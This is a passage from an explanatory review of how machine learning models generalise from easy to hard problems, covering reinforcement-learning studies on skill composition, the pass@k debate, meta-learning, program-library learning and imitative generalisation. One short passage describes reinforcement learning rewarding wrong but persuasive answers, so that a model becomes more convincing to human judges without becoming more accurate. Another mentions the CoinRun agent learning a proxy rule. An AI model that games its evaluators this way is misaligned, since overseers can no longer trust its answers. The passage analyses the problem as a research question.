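The step-by-step calculation assumed that a model can chain together steps it has learned separately. Several studies suggest that it often can't. In *OMEGA* (2025), reinforcement learning trained models on pairs of mathematical skills, but never on problems that needed both. The models often scored above 69% on each skill alone, yet almost always failed when a solution had to integrate the two. The exceptions were conceptually close skills that training had reinforced strongly enough.

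*Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) compares training a model on single operations on data structures, such as lists, with training it on sequences of these operations. In a single-operation task, the model might insert 4 at position 2 of the list [1, 2, 3], counting from zero, which gives [1, 2, 4, 3]. In a combined task, it might also have to delete the item at position 0, then insert 5 at position 1, and report only the final list, [2, 5, 4, 3].

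Training on single operations usually improved the model at single operations but did not reliably help with sequences. Training on sequences improved both. The difference was small when a sequence repeated one operation, larger when insertions and deletions alternated, and largest when the model had to work through separate branches and then merge their results. In the branching problems, models trained on single operations soon fell to almost zero as the problems grew, although they were nearly perfect on the single operations. When insertions and deletions alternated, He and colleagues found the same overall pattern in three families of model. In a small trial with software tools, practice at calling one function also helped little with requests that needed several.

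Both groups trained for the same number of steps, but each sequence contains several operations, so the models trained on sequences got more practice. Extra practice is unlikely to explain the whole result, because these models were not much better than the others at single operations.

He and colleagues offer a mathematical explanation:

chance of failing a combined task ≤ C × error rate on single operations

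C measures how well single-operation practice covers the situations that come up in a sequence. For each situation, the expected number of appearances in a sequence is divided by the situation's share of practice, and C is the largest result. If situations appear in the same proportions in practice and in sequences, C equals the number of steps. A 1% error rate on single operations then allows up to 20% of 20-step sequences to fail. But if one situation accounts for 10% of those steps and only 1% of practice, C is at least 2/0.01 = 200, and the limit on the failure rate rises to 200%, which guarantees nothing. Where branches merge, single-operation practice may never include the relevant situation, so even perfect scores on single operations wouldn't ensure success on sequences.

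Transfer from harder problems to easier ones is easier to explain. The first step of a sequence is a single operation. If a mistake in that step always makes the final answer wrong, a model that rarely fails on sequences must rarely get the first step wrong.

Training on short combinations of skills may prepare a model for long ones better than training on each skill separately. The models that He and colleagues trained on short sequences also did better on longer ones, although their accuracy fell with length. *Composition-RL* (2026) tested the idea by joining two problems so that the second needs a value from the answer to the first. Models trained on these pairs were more accurate on chains of three problems than models trained on the original separate problems.

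| Model size (parameters) | Trained on separate problems | Trained on pairs |
|---|---|---|
| 4 billion | 40.3% | 69.4% |
| 8 billion | 46.4% | 73.7% |
| 14 billion | 70.1% | 80.4% |
| 30 billion | 58.5% | 78.4% |

### Whether a model can learn to combine skills by itself

It is less clear whether reinforcement learning can teach a model to combine skills when it has never seen this done. Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, claim that it can. They asked whether a model that knows two functions for transforming strings of letters can learn to apply one to the result of the other. *From Reasoning Traces to Reusable Modules* (2026) reuses 24 of these functions in a similar test, where the prompt gives the functions' names but not their definitions, so the model must have learned the functions earlier to work out an answer.

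According to an author comment that accompanied the string-function study, a model with the necessary basic skills can learn a general ability to combine them through "properly incentivized" reinforcement learning, but not through supervised fine-tuning.

Krishnamurthy and colleagues got a different result when they linked their arithmetic problems into chains. Before reinforcement learning, they showed one version of the model worked solutions to two-part chains and another version only separate problems. They then trained both on chains of three to five parts. The first version improved substantially, but the second did not improve at all, although it could solve the parts. The researchers describe this as in tension with the string-function result.

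Different starting points might explain the disagreement. A model that has never linked two problems may fail almost every attempt at a chain of three to five, which leaves GRPO with almost no successes to reinforce. Krishnamurthy and colleagues did not try reinforcement learning without worked examples on two-part chains, where the model might occasionally succeed by chance. If it succeeded and then learned longer chains, the string-function claim would hold for their task as well. If it still learned nothing, worked examples would appear to be necessary.

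### The same procedure in different words

The planning models in *Can Large Language Models Generalize Procedures Across Representations?* generalised less well to new representations than to larger problems. The task is to find the shortest time needed to finish a set of steps, some of which can run in parallel. For example, two parallel steps of 5 and 15 minutes take 15 minutes. GRPO did better on larger problems than any other method in the study. But when a model trained on networks of nodes and links was given the same task in ordinary language, it added up all the times, which would give 20 minutes in this example.

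Training on both representations helped when networks came first. A 1.5-billion-parameter model that spent 40 training steps on networks and then 40 on ordinary language solved 78.2% of the ordinary-language problems. It solved 69.8% with all 80 steps on ordinary language, and 43.1% when the order was reversed.

The benefit came from starting with a form that the model learned quickly. Computer code seems just as explicit as a network, but the model reached only about 34% accuracy after 40 steps on code. After further training on ordinary language, it scored 38.2%, below the 53.8% it reached with 40 steps on ordinary language alone. A first stage seems to help only if the model masters it. This fits the third view and suggests that whether the model can master a problem is a more useful definition of "easy" than how simple the problem looks to a person.

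### Whether the model could already solve the hard problems

Better results on hard problems after reinforcement learning could again come from either new learning or elicitation. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, tried to distinguish the two by giving each model many attempts. Their measure, pass@k, is the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. For a problem that the model solves with probability p,

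pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

Models trained with reinforcement learning did better than the original models when each had one attempt at a problem, including on competition problems harder than most of those in the training set. The original models overtook them when given tens or hundreds of attempts. On one set of science and mathematics questions, the original 32-billion-parameter model led by about 9 percentage points with 128 attempts per question.

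Training can raise a model's average score with one attempt while reducing the number of problems it can solve in many attempts. Suppose a test has two problems, and the original model solves each 5% of the time. After training, it solves one 90% of the time and never solves the other. Its average score with one attempt rises from 5% to 45%. But with 128 attempts at each problem, the original model would almost certainly solve both, while the trained model would solve only one. Yue and colleagues found that as training progressed, scores with one attempt rose while the share of problems solved within 256 attempts fell.

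With so many attempts, a model might reach the right answer by luck, so Yue and colleagues read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest grade-school problems that each model could solve. The original model had at least one sound solution to 24 of 25 problems, and the trained model to 23 of 25. On the hardest solvable problems from a competition, the original model had one for five of six, and the trained model for four of six. These checks cover few problems, but the same pattern appeared in programming, where a program is unlikely to pass a full set of tests by chance.

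This is good evidence for the elicitation hypothesis on ordinary mathematics and programming. It also suggests a danger in training only on easy problems. If that training removes a rare approach that only hard problems need, later training on hard problems may have no successes to build on.

A model that solves a problem once in a thousand attempts doesn't have a useful ability to solve it. The model has a 64% chance of at least one success in 1,024 attempts, but only a 1.6% chance in a group of 16. If training on easier problems raised the success rate to 20%, pass@k would barely change for large k.

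Several studies dispute the broader conclusion that reinforcement learning can't take a model beyond its original abilities. E2H Reasoner's developers report that it outperforms the original models even at higher values of k in pass@k. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) also argues that reinforcement learning can extend a model's abilities. The comment on the string-function study says that as the number of attempts grows, the gap between the models shrinks on easy problems but widens dramatically on difficult ones. Park and colleagues consider pass@k too coarse to show which skills a model acquires or in what order.

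Krishnamurthy and colleagues agree with Yue on this point, since they saw no new reasoning patterns emerge. But they add that other researchers appear to have found new abilities after long training on hard problems, and they leave open how this might happen.

The studies' results conflict less than their conclusions, because they tested different kinds of task. Yue and colleagues mostly tested familiar kinds of mathematics and programming, which pretraining would have covered well. The string-function study tested combinations of invented functions, for which the original model had much less relevant training to draw on. Whether combining two known functions counts as a new skill is partly a matter of definition. For easy-to-hard generalisation, the more useful measure is how often a model trained on easy problems solves hard ones within a realistic number of attempts, compared with the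 same model after equal training on hard problems.

### When a program can check the hard cases

A program can check the answers to every task discussed so far. Formal proofs are the clearest example. In Lean, a language for writing mathematics, a program verifies every step of a proof, so it can check a very hard proof as reliably as an easy one.

After seeing a weakness in Countdown, Park and colleagues looked for the same one in Goedel-Prover-V2, a 32-billion-parameter model trained to write Lean proofs. They examined proofs that split into two parts. Of the worked proofs that the model had learned from before reinforcement learning, 35% were right-heavy, meaning that most of the work was in the second part. After reinforcement learning, 29% of the model's own proofs of the same statements were right-heavy. On a different set of statements, 13% of the model's proofs were right-heavy, compared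 with about a third of the reference proofs. This fits the idea that reinforcement learning favours structures that a model can already handle. But Park and colleagues didn't have the model as it was just before reinforcement learning, so some of the change may have come from the earlier training.

With a reliable checker, developers can start with easy problems and then train directly on hard ones as soon as the model begins to solve them, without anyone writing a solution. Success on difficult proofs or competition mathematics can therefore show that reinforcement learning works on hard problems without showing that a concept learned from easy ones extends to them. To test that, developers would have to withhold all rewards on hard problems and use the checker only to score the final test, as Park and colleagues did with larger Countdown puzzles.

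Concepts such as toxicity or the soundness of an informal argument have no such check. Suppose a model makes 16 attempts to judge a difficult argument. One is right, and four are wrong but persuasive enough for a human judge to accept. All five receive a reward of 1 and an advantage of about +1.5. Training reinforces the four wrong answers along with the right one, and the model may become more persuasive without becoming more accurate.

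An evaluator trained on easy cases, like those of Sun and colleagues, could replace the human judge, but it would have to extend the concept to hard cases itself. Rewarding only the easy cases avoids the judge's mistakes, but the model could still learn any rule that earns the same rewards, as the CoinRun agent did when it learned to run to the right. More attempts would not help, because the scores are the only evidence of which answer in a group of 16 is correct.

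## Whether training objectives taken from human learning work in machines

When easy examples fit more than one rule, people tend to reuse rules that have worked before and distrust explanations that sound absurd, even if they fit every case so far. On the fourth view, training should give machines similar preferences. Four proposals try to do this by changing the objective, the quantity that training minimises or maximises.

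### Practising generalisation itself

The most direct proposal is to train a model to generalise. In meta-learning, a model works through many small tasks and gets better at learning new ones. An easy-to-hard version would show it easy examples of each task, ask it harder questions about the same task, and minimise

Σ (over tasks) Σ (over hard questions) loss(f(question, easy examples), correct answer)

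This loss is measured only on hard cases, so a rule that fits the easy examples but fails on the hard questions gets a high loss. Training on easy cases alone would not penalise that failure, because its loss does not include hard cases.

Lake and Baroni (2023), in *Human-like systematic generalization through a meta-learning neural network*, tested a closely related objective called meta-learning for compositionality. It is modelled on people's ability to combine a new word with words they already know. For example, a child who learns "skip" can immediately understand "skip backwards". The philosophers Jerry Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn argued in 1988 that neural networks lack this ability.

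A network with about 1.4 million parameters was trained on 100,000 small invented languages, each with its own random rules for turning words into rows of coloured circles. For each language, it saw 14 instructions with their answers and had to answer 10 new ones. Word meanings changed between languages, so the network couldn't memorise them and had to work them out from the examples each time. The new instructions were not systematically harder than the examples, which is the main difference from the easy-to-hard version.

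Lake and Baroni then gave the network and 25 people a language that neither had seen:

- "dax", "wif" and "lug" mean red, green and blue.
- "fep" repeats a colour three times, so "dax fep" is red, red, red.
- "blicket" alternates two colours, so "wif blicket dax" is green, red, green.
- "kiki" reverses the order of what comes before and after it, so "dax kiki lug" is blue, red.

Someone who has worked this out can answer "wif blicket dax kiki lug" with blue, green, red, green. People answered correctly 80.7% of the time, and 72.5% of the time when the correct answer was longer than any in the examples. The network scored 82.4% and 77.8% when it sampled its answers according to their probabilities, and made no mistakes when it always gave its most probable answer.

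These figures come from the most systematic of ten training runs. The network also matches people closely partly because Lake and Baroni paired about 20% of the practice questions with the kinds of mistakes people make. The comparison with ordinary training is more informative. When they trained the same kind of network on just the 14 examples, it got every new instruction wrong in all ten runs. Its accuracy did not improve when they first trained it on all the practice languages without showing it each language's examples alongside the questions.

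The method also did well on two standard tests of how networks handle new words and combinations. In SCAN, the network translates commands into actions. In one part of the test, "jump" appears only on its own in the training data, and the network must then follow commands such as "jump around right twice". The error rate on these commands was 99.27% with ordinary training and 0.22% with meta-learning. In COGS, the network translates sentences into logical formulas, and meta-learning reduced the error rate on new uses of words from 6.08% to 0.87%.

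But the network got everything wrong on the tests closest to easy-to-hard generalisation, in which SCAN required longer sequences of actions and COGS used three new kinds of sentence structure. Lake and Baroni conclude that the method works when a new task resembles the practice tasks, even if the new task's questions don't resemble its examples. All the practice for SCAN came from its training data, so the network never practised on sequences as long as those in the length test.

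Other work supports the idea that practice on many tasks changes what a network infers from a few examples. *Modelling cognitive flexibility with deep neural networks* describes such training as giving a network a prior over tasks. In *The dynamic interplay between in-context and in-weight learning in humans and neural networks*, a meta-trained network could handle combinations of colours and animals that were missing from its examples. Like people, it did better when related examples were grouped than when they were shuffled.

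### Where the hard answers come from

The objection to training for generalisation is that it needs correct answers to hard questions. Nobody has these for the concept of interest, so they must come from other tasks. The model then no longer has to get from easy cases to hard ones unaided, but it must transfer what it learned on those tasks to the concept of interest.

Suppose a learner practises addition in bases 3 to 9. In each base, it sees sums without carries and then answers sums with carries, and training corrects its mistakes. If it then sees only carry-free sums in base 10, it will probably still carry when a column reaches ten, because it learned to do so from the sums with carries in the other bases.

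Now suppose the new task is about a combination lock with two dials. Each dial returns to 0 after 9 without affecting the other, so turning the dials from 27 by 4 and 5 places gives 62, and dropping the carry is correct. If no dial passes 9 in the examples, they look exactly like ordinary sums that need no carrying, and the learner will probably answer 72. If 95 of 100 practice tasks had used carrying and five had worked like the lock, a learner that had learned these proportions would favour carrying by 19 to 1. This is sensible for another task from the same mixture, but it may be a poor choice for a different kind of task.

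The objection is right about where the information comes from, but it doesn't rule out this kind of training, because answers to hard problems are plentiful in arithmetic, programming and many games. Ordinary pretraining may already provide some practice of this kind, since textbook chapters often start with easy worked examples and end with harder exercises and their answers.

Meta-training could also discourage a model from imitating its labellers' mistakes. Developers could put typical human errors in the easy examples of the practice tasks but score the hard questions against the correct answers. A model that imitated the errors would score worse on the hard questions, so training would push it towards giving correct answers even when the labels are wrong.

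Models practise on tasks that a program can usually check, and what they learn may not transfer to concepts such as toxicity, which a program can't check. A model might learn to ignore labellers' mistakes in arithmetic but still copy their mistakes when it judges arguments. Lake and Baroni acknowledge that their method doesn't guarantee success on tasks unlike the practice ones.

### Building rules from a growing library

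A second proposal imitates the way people build new concepts from old ones. Zhao's participants found a complex rule more often when they had already worked out part of it. Ellis, Wong and colleagues (2020), in *DreamCoder*, built a system that learns in a similar way by writing short programs. It keeps a library of operations, adds to it as it solves problems, and minimises

length of the library + Σ length of the program for each task

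where each program must reproduce its task's examples. Lengths are in bits and come from probabilities. A program or library with probability P has a length of −log₂ P, so the shortest solution is also the most probable one.

An invented example shows why storing a rule helps. Suppose a learner starts with 16 operations, so naming one takes log₂ 16 = 4 bits. A sequence of six operations finds the largest number in a list. The learner has solved three easy tasks, each using this sequence plus two more operations. A harder task, which compares the largest numbers in two lists, uses the sequence twice plus three more operations.

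| | Sequence not stored | Sequence stored as a 17th operation |
|---|---|---|
| Addition to the library | 0 bits | 24 bits |
| Programs for the three easy tasks | 96 bits | 37 bits |
| Total | 96 bits | 61 bits |
| Operations in the harder program | 15 | 5 |
| Programs of that length | 16¹⁵, about 10¹⁸ | 17⁵, about 1.4 million |

A computer that tried a million programs a second could need about 37,000 years to find the harder program without the stored sequence, but less than two seconds with it. Storing the sequence reduces the total number of bits only because several tasks share it. With a single easy task, it would increase the total from 32 bits to 36.

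DreamCoder works in cycles. It first searches for programs that solve its tasks, with a neural network suggesting which operations to try. It then rewrites these programs to expose parts they share, and adds to its library the parts that most reduce the total length of the code. Finally, it trains the network on the solved tasks and on new ones it invents by combining operations from the library.

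In one test, Ellis and colleagues gave the system 109 training tasks about lists of numbers, each with 15 examples of inputs and outputs. It learned to filter a list, used that to find the largest number, used that to find the nth largest, and finally sorted whole lists. Its sorting program makes five calls to the library, and the system found it in less than ten minutes. Written in the original operations, the same program makes 32 calls, and Ellis and colleagues estimate that finding that version by brute force would take more than 10⁷² years.

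The system also improved at tasks it had not trained on. Before learning, it solved 3.7% of 108 text-editing problems from a programming competition within ten minutes each. After learning from 128 other problems, it solved 79.6%. Ellis and colleagues compared the full system with versions that couldn't extend the library, had no neural network to guide the search, or stored whole solutions instead of shared parts. The full system solved the most new tasks in every domain they compared.

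These results support the third view, because each level of the library makes the next one easier to find. But they don't show that a learner can do without hard examples. The system had to find a sorting program itself, but it was given correctly sorted lists and could check every program it tried against them. A pupil who has seen only carry-free sums has no such examples to show whether a method of carrying is right.

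A library can also affect which rule a learner prefers when the evidence fits more than one. Dropping the carry is simpler than carrying if the learner has to build both rules from scratch. But suppose the library has 17 equally likely operations, and ordinary addition is one of them, while dropping the carry takes three. The odds then favour carrying by 17², or 289, to 1. The learner would have acquired addition from tasks that involved carries, so this preference, like the one from meta-learning, depends on answers to hard problems in other tasks.

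### Programs that revise programs

People seem to find rules after considering far fewer possibilities than such searches do. *Symbolic metaprogram search improves learning efficiency and explains rule learning in humans* (Rule, Piantadosi and colleagues, 2024) suggests that people reason backwards from the examples instead of guessing whole rules. The model's language is fixed, but it includes operations that revise programs as well as operations on numbers and lists.

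One rule turns [1, 3, 9, 7] into [1, 1, 3, 3, 9, 9, 7, 7]. To learn it, the model can first store the examples as they are, which gives a program that works only for those lists. A second operation breaks each example into its first element and the rest of the list. A third compares the pieces, keeps what they have in common and replaces what differs with a variable. This produces a general rule that writes the first element twice, then does the same to the rest of the list.

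The model looks for the recipe with the highest value of

log P(examples | program) + ½ [log P(recipe) + log P(program)]

where the recipe is the series of revisions and the program is what they produce. The first term rewards fit and the other two reward simplicity. The recipe for a rule can be short even if the finished program is long. Removing either of the simplicity terms made the model much worse.

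Rule and colleagues compared the model with 389 people on 100 rules about lists. People predicted the output for a new list, saw the correct answer, and repeated this 11 times for each rule. They were right 52% of the time on average. With 5,000 search steps per prediction, the model learned at about the rate of a typical person, and even with 20 steps it stayed within the range of human performance. A similar model without the revising operations searched for five million steps, and its best programs were still worse on average than those the first model found in 5,000.

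The comparison favours the model, since Rule and colleagues chose most of the rules to suit the kinds of reasoning it can do. Even so, the model is weak on recursive rules, which matter for easy-to-hard generalisation. A recursive rule applies the same step again and again until the list runs out, so one rule can cover lists of any length. The model found non-recursive solutions to non-recursive problems in 97% of runs, but recursive solutions to recursive problems in only 34%. It got nothing right on 12 of the rules, all of them recursive. These included adding up a list and reversing it, which people get right well over half the time.

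### Choosing explanations that people find plausible

The third proposal leaves the generalising to people. *Imitative Generalisation (AKA ‘Learning the Prior’)* (Barnes, 2021) explains this idea, which is Paul Christiano's, with an example about dog breeds. Every husky in the labelled photographs is standing on snow, but some in the unlabelled ones are on grass. A neural network could label the first set perfectly by recognising snow. People would think it absurd to define a husky by the ground it stands on, and the proposal uses this judgement to choose between that rule and one based on the dog itself.

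Training searches for a written explanation z, such as a set of instructions for recognising each breed, that maximises

log prior(z) + Σ log P(yᵢ | xᵢ, z)

The first term measures how plausible people find the explanation, and the second measures how well it helps them label the easy cases. Here xᵢ is a labelled photograph, yᵢ is its label, and P is the probability that people give to the label after reading the explanation z. People then use the best explanation to label the hard cases.

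Asking people about every possible explanation would take too long, so models learn to imitate their judgements. The models keep learning from new human judgements as the search moves to other explanations. A final model learns from the labels people give to some of the hard photographs, then labels the rest. Each model therefore handles only the kind of case it trained on.

Suppose people give a prior probability of 1 in 10 to "a husky is a large, fluffy dog that looks like a wolf" and 1 in 1,000 to "a husky is any dog on snow". With either explanation, they would assign a 95% probability to the correct label for each of 100 photographs. The objective adds the natural logarithms of the prior and the label probabilities, so the first explanation scores −2.3 − 5.1 = −7.4 and the second scores −6.9 − 5.1 = −12.0. The sensible explanation scores higher, although both fit the labels equally well.

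But snow is easier to recognise than a breed. If people using the snow rule gave each correct label a probability of 99.9%, the rule would score −6.9 − 0.1 = −7.0 and beat the breed rule. The second term grows with the number of photographs while the first stays the same, so a large set of easy cases can outweigh people's good sense. One labelled husky on grass would reverse the result again, because the snow rule would give that label a very low probability.

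The proposal is meant to avoid the human simulator from the vault example and to give people the knowledge the model would have used, so that their own answers improve. Its main advantage over meta-learning is that it needs no correct answers to hard cases, even from other tasks.

Barnes describes it as "more of a research proposal than an algorithm" and reports no experiments. Several difficulties are unsolved:

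- **Search:** Training can't adjust a text by small steps in the way it adjusts the numbers in a network, so finding a good explanation is hard. People could suggest explanations for a model to imitate, but this might not be enough.
- **Length:** An explanation that held everything a large model knows would be far too long to read. People would need help from other AI systems to find the relevant parts, and those systems would have to be trustworthy.
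- **Knowledge that is hard to put into words:** People recognise dogs partly by unconscious pattern-matching. It is even less clear how instructions could convey what a model knows about how proteins fold.

One response to the last difficulty is to make the explanation a neural network with notes on what its parts do. A note might label a unit as a detector of dogs' ears, for example. People could then use the network without understanding every calculation in it, but the notes might be wrong. A note that labelled a snow detector as a husky detector would work just as well on the labelled photographs. People might spot the mistake if they could see that ears and fur had no effect on the detector, but nobody knows whether they could check a large network this way.

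The explanation also has to suit its readers. The forum post *The Power to Teach Concepts Better* advises giving people examples before general statements, because general statements overload their limited working memory. An explanation for people would probably need examples too. The post adds that a mind with more working memory wouldn't need this help, so some good ways to teach people may compensate for limits that machines don't share.

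A deeper problem is that correct explanations can sound implausible. If the easy cases fit a popular misconception as well as they fit the truth, the objective will favour whichever people find more believable. The proposal is therefore safest where people have good intuitions and lack only information, as with the dogs.

### Matching people's sense of similarity

The fourth proposal has the most evidence from large pretrained models, though only from models that process images. Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning machine and human visual representations across abstraction levels*, note that people organise concepts in a hierarchy, so that a dog and a fish are both animals even though they look different. Vision models are good at representing two breeds of dog as similar, but much less reliable about broad categories. One model placed lizards close to some plants and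 fruits, apparently because the images had similar colours, textures or backgrounds.

The training data came from a simple task in which people look at three pictures and pick the odd one out, which leaves the two they find most alike. For a model, the probability of choosing pictures a and b as the most alike is

P(a, b) = exp(S_ab) / [exp(S_ab) + exp(S_ac) + exp(S_bc)]

where S is the similarity between the model's internal representations of two pictures. Training minimises the difference between these probabilities and people's:

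loss = Σ P_people × log(P_people / P_model), over the three pairs

Suppose a model gives a lizard and a fern a similarity of 2, the lizard and a dog 1, and the dog and the fern 0. It then pairs the lizard with the fern 67% of the time and with the dog 24% of the time. If people pair the lizard with the dog 80% of the time, training will move the lizard towards the dog and away from the fern.

Muttenthaler and colleagues had 4.7 million answers from 12,340 people, but these covered only 1,854 pictures. They used the answers to adjust one large vision model, the teacher, until it imitated people's choices and their levels of certainty. They then had the teacher judge ten million sets of three photographs from ImageNet, a large public collection, and trained other vision models on its judgements.

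On new sets of three pictures from broadly different categories, the original models agreed with the majority of people 36–57% of the time, compared with 33% for guessing. After training, they agreed with the majority 66–69% of the time, more often than people agreed with one another (62%).

The more important question is whether this helped with tasks other than judging similarity. Muttenthaler and colleagues tested the models in three ways, training a simple classifier on their representations each time:

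- **One example per category:** The models had to sort images such as birds, flowers and scenes after seeing a single labelled example of each kind. Accuracy improved in 32 of 40 comparisons, and on pictures of pets one model became 2.7 times as accurate.
- **Unfamiliar members of a category:** The test images came from different subgroups than the training images, as when someone learns "dog" from some breeds and is tested on others. Every type of model improved on all four sets.
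- **Misleading photographs:** ImageNet-A contains natural photographs that models tend to misclassify and people handle better. Every model improved, by up to 9.5 percentage points.

These are real gains on hard cases, and the people who judged similarity did not have to label such cases. But the cases are hard because they are unlike the training images or confuse models. None of the tests requires a long series of steps, and people can label nearly all the images themselves. The results therefore support copying people on tasks that people already do well.

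The effect is less clear where people do badly. Someone who believes a myth would probably group it with true statements, and a model trained to match that judgement could learn the same mistake. Muttenthaler and colleagues acknowledge that human judgement has flaws and may vary between people and cultures, and that perfect agreement with it may not be desirable. Their method also ignores context, although a lizard and a fern do belong together if the question is about colour.

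### From small tasks to language models

None of these experiments used its new objective to train a large language model. Any language models in the experiments were included for comparison.

| Proposal | What the researchers trained | Source of answers to hard cases during training | Language models in the study |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta-learning for compositionality | A network with 1.4 million parameters | Other tasks | GPT-4, for comparison |
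| Growing library | A system that writes short programs | Examples of the hard tasks themselves | None |
| Programs that revise programs | No training; a search through programs | Examples of the rule itself | Codex, for comparison |
| Imitative generalisation | Nothing yet | People with a written explanation | None |
| Human similarity judgements | Large pretrained vision models | None needed | Two Gemini models, for comparison |

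The language models did worse in these comparisons, but the results are partly out of date because far more capable language models have appeared since. *Can AI Grasp Related Concepts After Learning Only One?*, a 2023 article from the Association of American Universities, reports that people and the meta-trained network both outperformed ChatGPT and GPT-4 on the invented language. Codex, an early model for writing code, learned about as many of the list rules as a person at the 25th percentile. Gemini 2.0 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro chose the odd picture out about as well as the better vision models, or slightly better, but less well than the models trained on human judgements.

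Lake and Baroni suggest that their method could be applied to a language model by alternating between training it to predict ordinary text and having it practise with newly invented words. The words are invented because a pretrained model has already learned what "jump" means and would not have to infer it. Pretraining also makes any improvement harder to interpret, because the practice might only elicit an ability the model already has.

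Muttenthaler and colleagues expect a similar weakness in language models, which learn to tell likely words apart more than to relate them to unlikely ones. Similarity judgements about words or sentences might help, but their experiments don't test this.

Few people seem to be working on the wider question. *Human inductive biases*, a page in a survey of AI safety research, estimates that the equivalent of about four full-time researchers are looking for connections between human learning and deep learning. They hope that if people can learn honesty and trust, understanding how they do it could help future AI systems learn them too.

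Such concepts pose a different problem for program libraries. Ellis and colleagues' system can check whether a program sorts a list by running it and comparing the result with the example. No one has a short program for honesty or toxicity, and a library of list operations is unlikely to contain the parts for one. A language model could supply richer parts, such as a judgement of whether a remark is sarcastic, but each part would also have to work on hard cases.
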